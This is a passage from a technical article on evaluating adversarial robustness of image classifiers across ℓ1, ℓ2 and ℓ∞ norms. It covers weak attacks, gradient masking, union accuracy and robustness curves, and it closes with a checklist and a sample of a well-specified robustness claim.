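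A weak attack can also reverse a conclusion. Jin and colleagues add a penalty on correlations between weights during training. At one penalty strength, accuracy under the 20-step attack rises from 52.8% to 54.2%, but accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 47.1% to 46.5%.

Some models resist gradient-based search without being robust. Suppose a preprocessing step rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. The gradient of this step is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow, even if small changes that cross a rounding threshold would fool the classifier. If an evaluator uses a gradient attack in ℓ∞ and a gradient-free attack in ℓ1, the model will appear robust in ℓ∞ and fragile in ℓ1 because of the difference between the attacks, not because of a norm mismatch.

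An attack's search can be more thorough in one norm than in another, even when results are reported honestly. Scionis and colleagues compare AutoAttack with their ensemble of minimum-norm attacks, which uses up to 12,000 passes through the network per image. On one ImageNet model with ℓ∞ adversarial training, accuracy in ℓ∞ at 4/255 is almost the same under AutoAttack (53.9%) and the ensemble (54.1%). In ℓ2 at radius 3, it is 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Over all 30 models in the study, the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 29 in ℓ2, 20 in ℓ1 and 13 in ℓ∞, so it is best to run both and count an image as robust only if it is classified correctly under both. The ensemble contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fairly test defences that hide their gradients.

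Several checks catch weak attacks. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) attacks in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and reports results for 20 steps, 100 steps and AutoAttack. If accuracy drops a lot between 20 and 100 steps, the shorter attack had not finished. A gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one suggests hidden gradients, as does accuracy that stays high at a radius large enough to turn any image grey. A defence that uses random numbers needs testing over more than one draw. Talluri recounts how defences that clean images with a diffusion model collapsed once evaluators computed the gradients and sampled the randomness correctly. In the 2020 study that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

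### How much the norm matters

Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench ranks for ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255, with published robust accuracies between 43.2% and 71.1%. The attacks used five ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.3, five ℓ2 radii from 0.1 to 2 and four ℓ1 radii from 1 to 10. Compared with ℓ∞ alone, robustness was 12.3 points lower on average across norms and 23.5 points lower in the worst norm. The worst norm was ℓ1 for all four models that Talluri charts by norm.

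The direction of this result is credible, but its size is uncertain. Talluri averages the drops over the ten models but does not make clear how results at different radii enter those averages. The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, but the results section gives it as 11.2. The only ℓ1 attack was EAD, an older method, so the models may be less robust to ℓ1 attacks than the test suggests.

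The study by Scionis and colleagues supports that suspicion. It includes 12 CIFAR-10 models with ℓ∞ adversarial training, one of which scored zero in every norm. Under AutoAttack, the other 11 average 60.7% in ℓ∞ at 8/255 and 10.2% in ℓ1 at radius 12, which lets an attacker change 12 colour values across their full range. The same models average 65.6% in ℓ2 at radius 0.5, higher than in ℓ∞, but that radius is less than a third of the ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 to every colour value. Which norm gives the lowest accuracy depends on the radii, so the higher ℓ2 figure does not show that these models are more robust to ℓ2 attacks in general.

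The models also differ according to the norm they trained against. The first two in the table share an 18-layer architecture and come from the same research group.

| Norm in adversarial training | ℓ1, radius 12 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

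Separate figures for each norm still overstate robustness to an attacker who can choose the norm for each image. Suppose one of two images fails only under ℓ1 attacks and the other only under ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy is 50% in each norm, but the attacker can fool the model on both images, so union accuracy, the share of images that withstand every attack, is zero. Union accuracy can never exceed accuracy in the worst norm, so Talluri's 23.5 points, which use the worst norm for each model, are a lower bound on the drop in union accuracy for the same attacks.

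Jin and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 against several norms, each for a different set of radii, and tested them with AutoAttack:

| Radii for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

The two results differ by 22 points, though each was the best in its comparison. In the first row, ℓ1 is the limiting norm, because nearly every image that survives the ℓ1 attack also survives the others. In the second row, the limiting norm is ℓ2. Union accuracy is therefore almost meaningless unless the radii are reported with it.

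The figures are lower on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares three methods of training against all three norms. Union accuracy ranges from 15.2% to 18.2% on CIFAR-100, with radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. It ranges from 35.8% to 39.7% on ImageNet-100, with radii of 4/255, 2 and 75 in the same order.

Even a union accuracy measured with AutoAttack needs a further test when a defence has an unusual component, using an attack aimed at that component. The best of these methods is an example. Its network contains sub-networks called experts, some specialised in one norm, and a router that picks an expert for each input. Zhang and Wang designed an ℓ∞ attack that pushes the router towards the ℓ1 expert and fools that expert at the same time. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 14.6% under this attack and 19.7% under AutoAttack in ℓ∞. If the two attacks used the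 same radius, the true union accuracy is at most 14.6%, not the 18.2% measured with AutoAttack. With looser rules for choosing experts, the ImageNet-100 network scored 47.5% in ℓ∞ under AutoAttack and 15.7% under the targeted attack.

### Curves instead of points

Rankings change with the radius as well as with the norm. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten ℓ2 radii, 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, all ten models moved by at least two places.

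Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the attack radius. At ℓ2 radius 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks keeps 70.3% accuracy, and one trained against all three norms keeps 58.9%, but their accuracy curves cross at larger radii. Scionis and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, divided by the area for an ideal model that matches the best of the tested models on every image. The two networks then score almost the same, 59.5% and 60.4%. Using the area removes the need to pick one radius, but it also counts robustness at radii where the true label may have changed. Reporting the full curve, with a mark at the largest radius that preserves the label, avoids both problems.

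### What a robustness claim should include

A reader can check and compare a claim if it gives:

- the margin norm, if anyone knows it, since without it the three-distance diagnostic for norm mismatch cannot start
- the attack norm, and why it fits the attacker
- the radius, and the evidence that changes of this size leave the label intact
- the range and units of the inputs, and whether the attack acts before or after preprocessing
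- the attack, its number of steps and restarts, and any gradient-free or purpose-built attack
- the curve of robust accuracy against radius
- results for at least one norm that training did not use, such as ℓ1 or the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm for a model trained in ℓ∞
- union accuracy, with the radius for each norm
- the number of test images

Consider the claim "This model is robust to adversarial attacks, with 67.8% robust accuracy." The figure belongs to one of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models in the study by Scionis and colleagues. A fuller version, built from their results, would read:

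"We trained this network against ℓ∞ attacks and tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with colour values from 0 to 1. We ran AutoAttack and a 12,000-query ensemble of minimum-norm attacks, and we report the lower of the two accuracies. The network classified 67.8% of images correctly at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, 70.3% at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and 10.4% at ℓ1 radius 12. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, with a sampling error of up to about 3 points either way. We did not measure union accuracy, but at these radii it cannot exceed 10.4% on the same images. At least one model that is less accurate than this one at ℓ2 radius 0.5 is more accurate at some larger ℓ2 radius. We don't know of any input norm in which training maximised the margin, and we have not tested attacks designed for this network."
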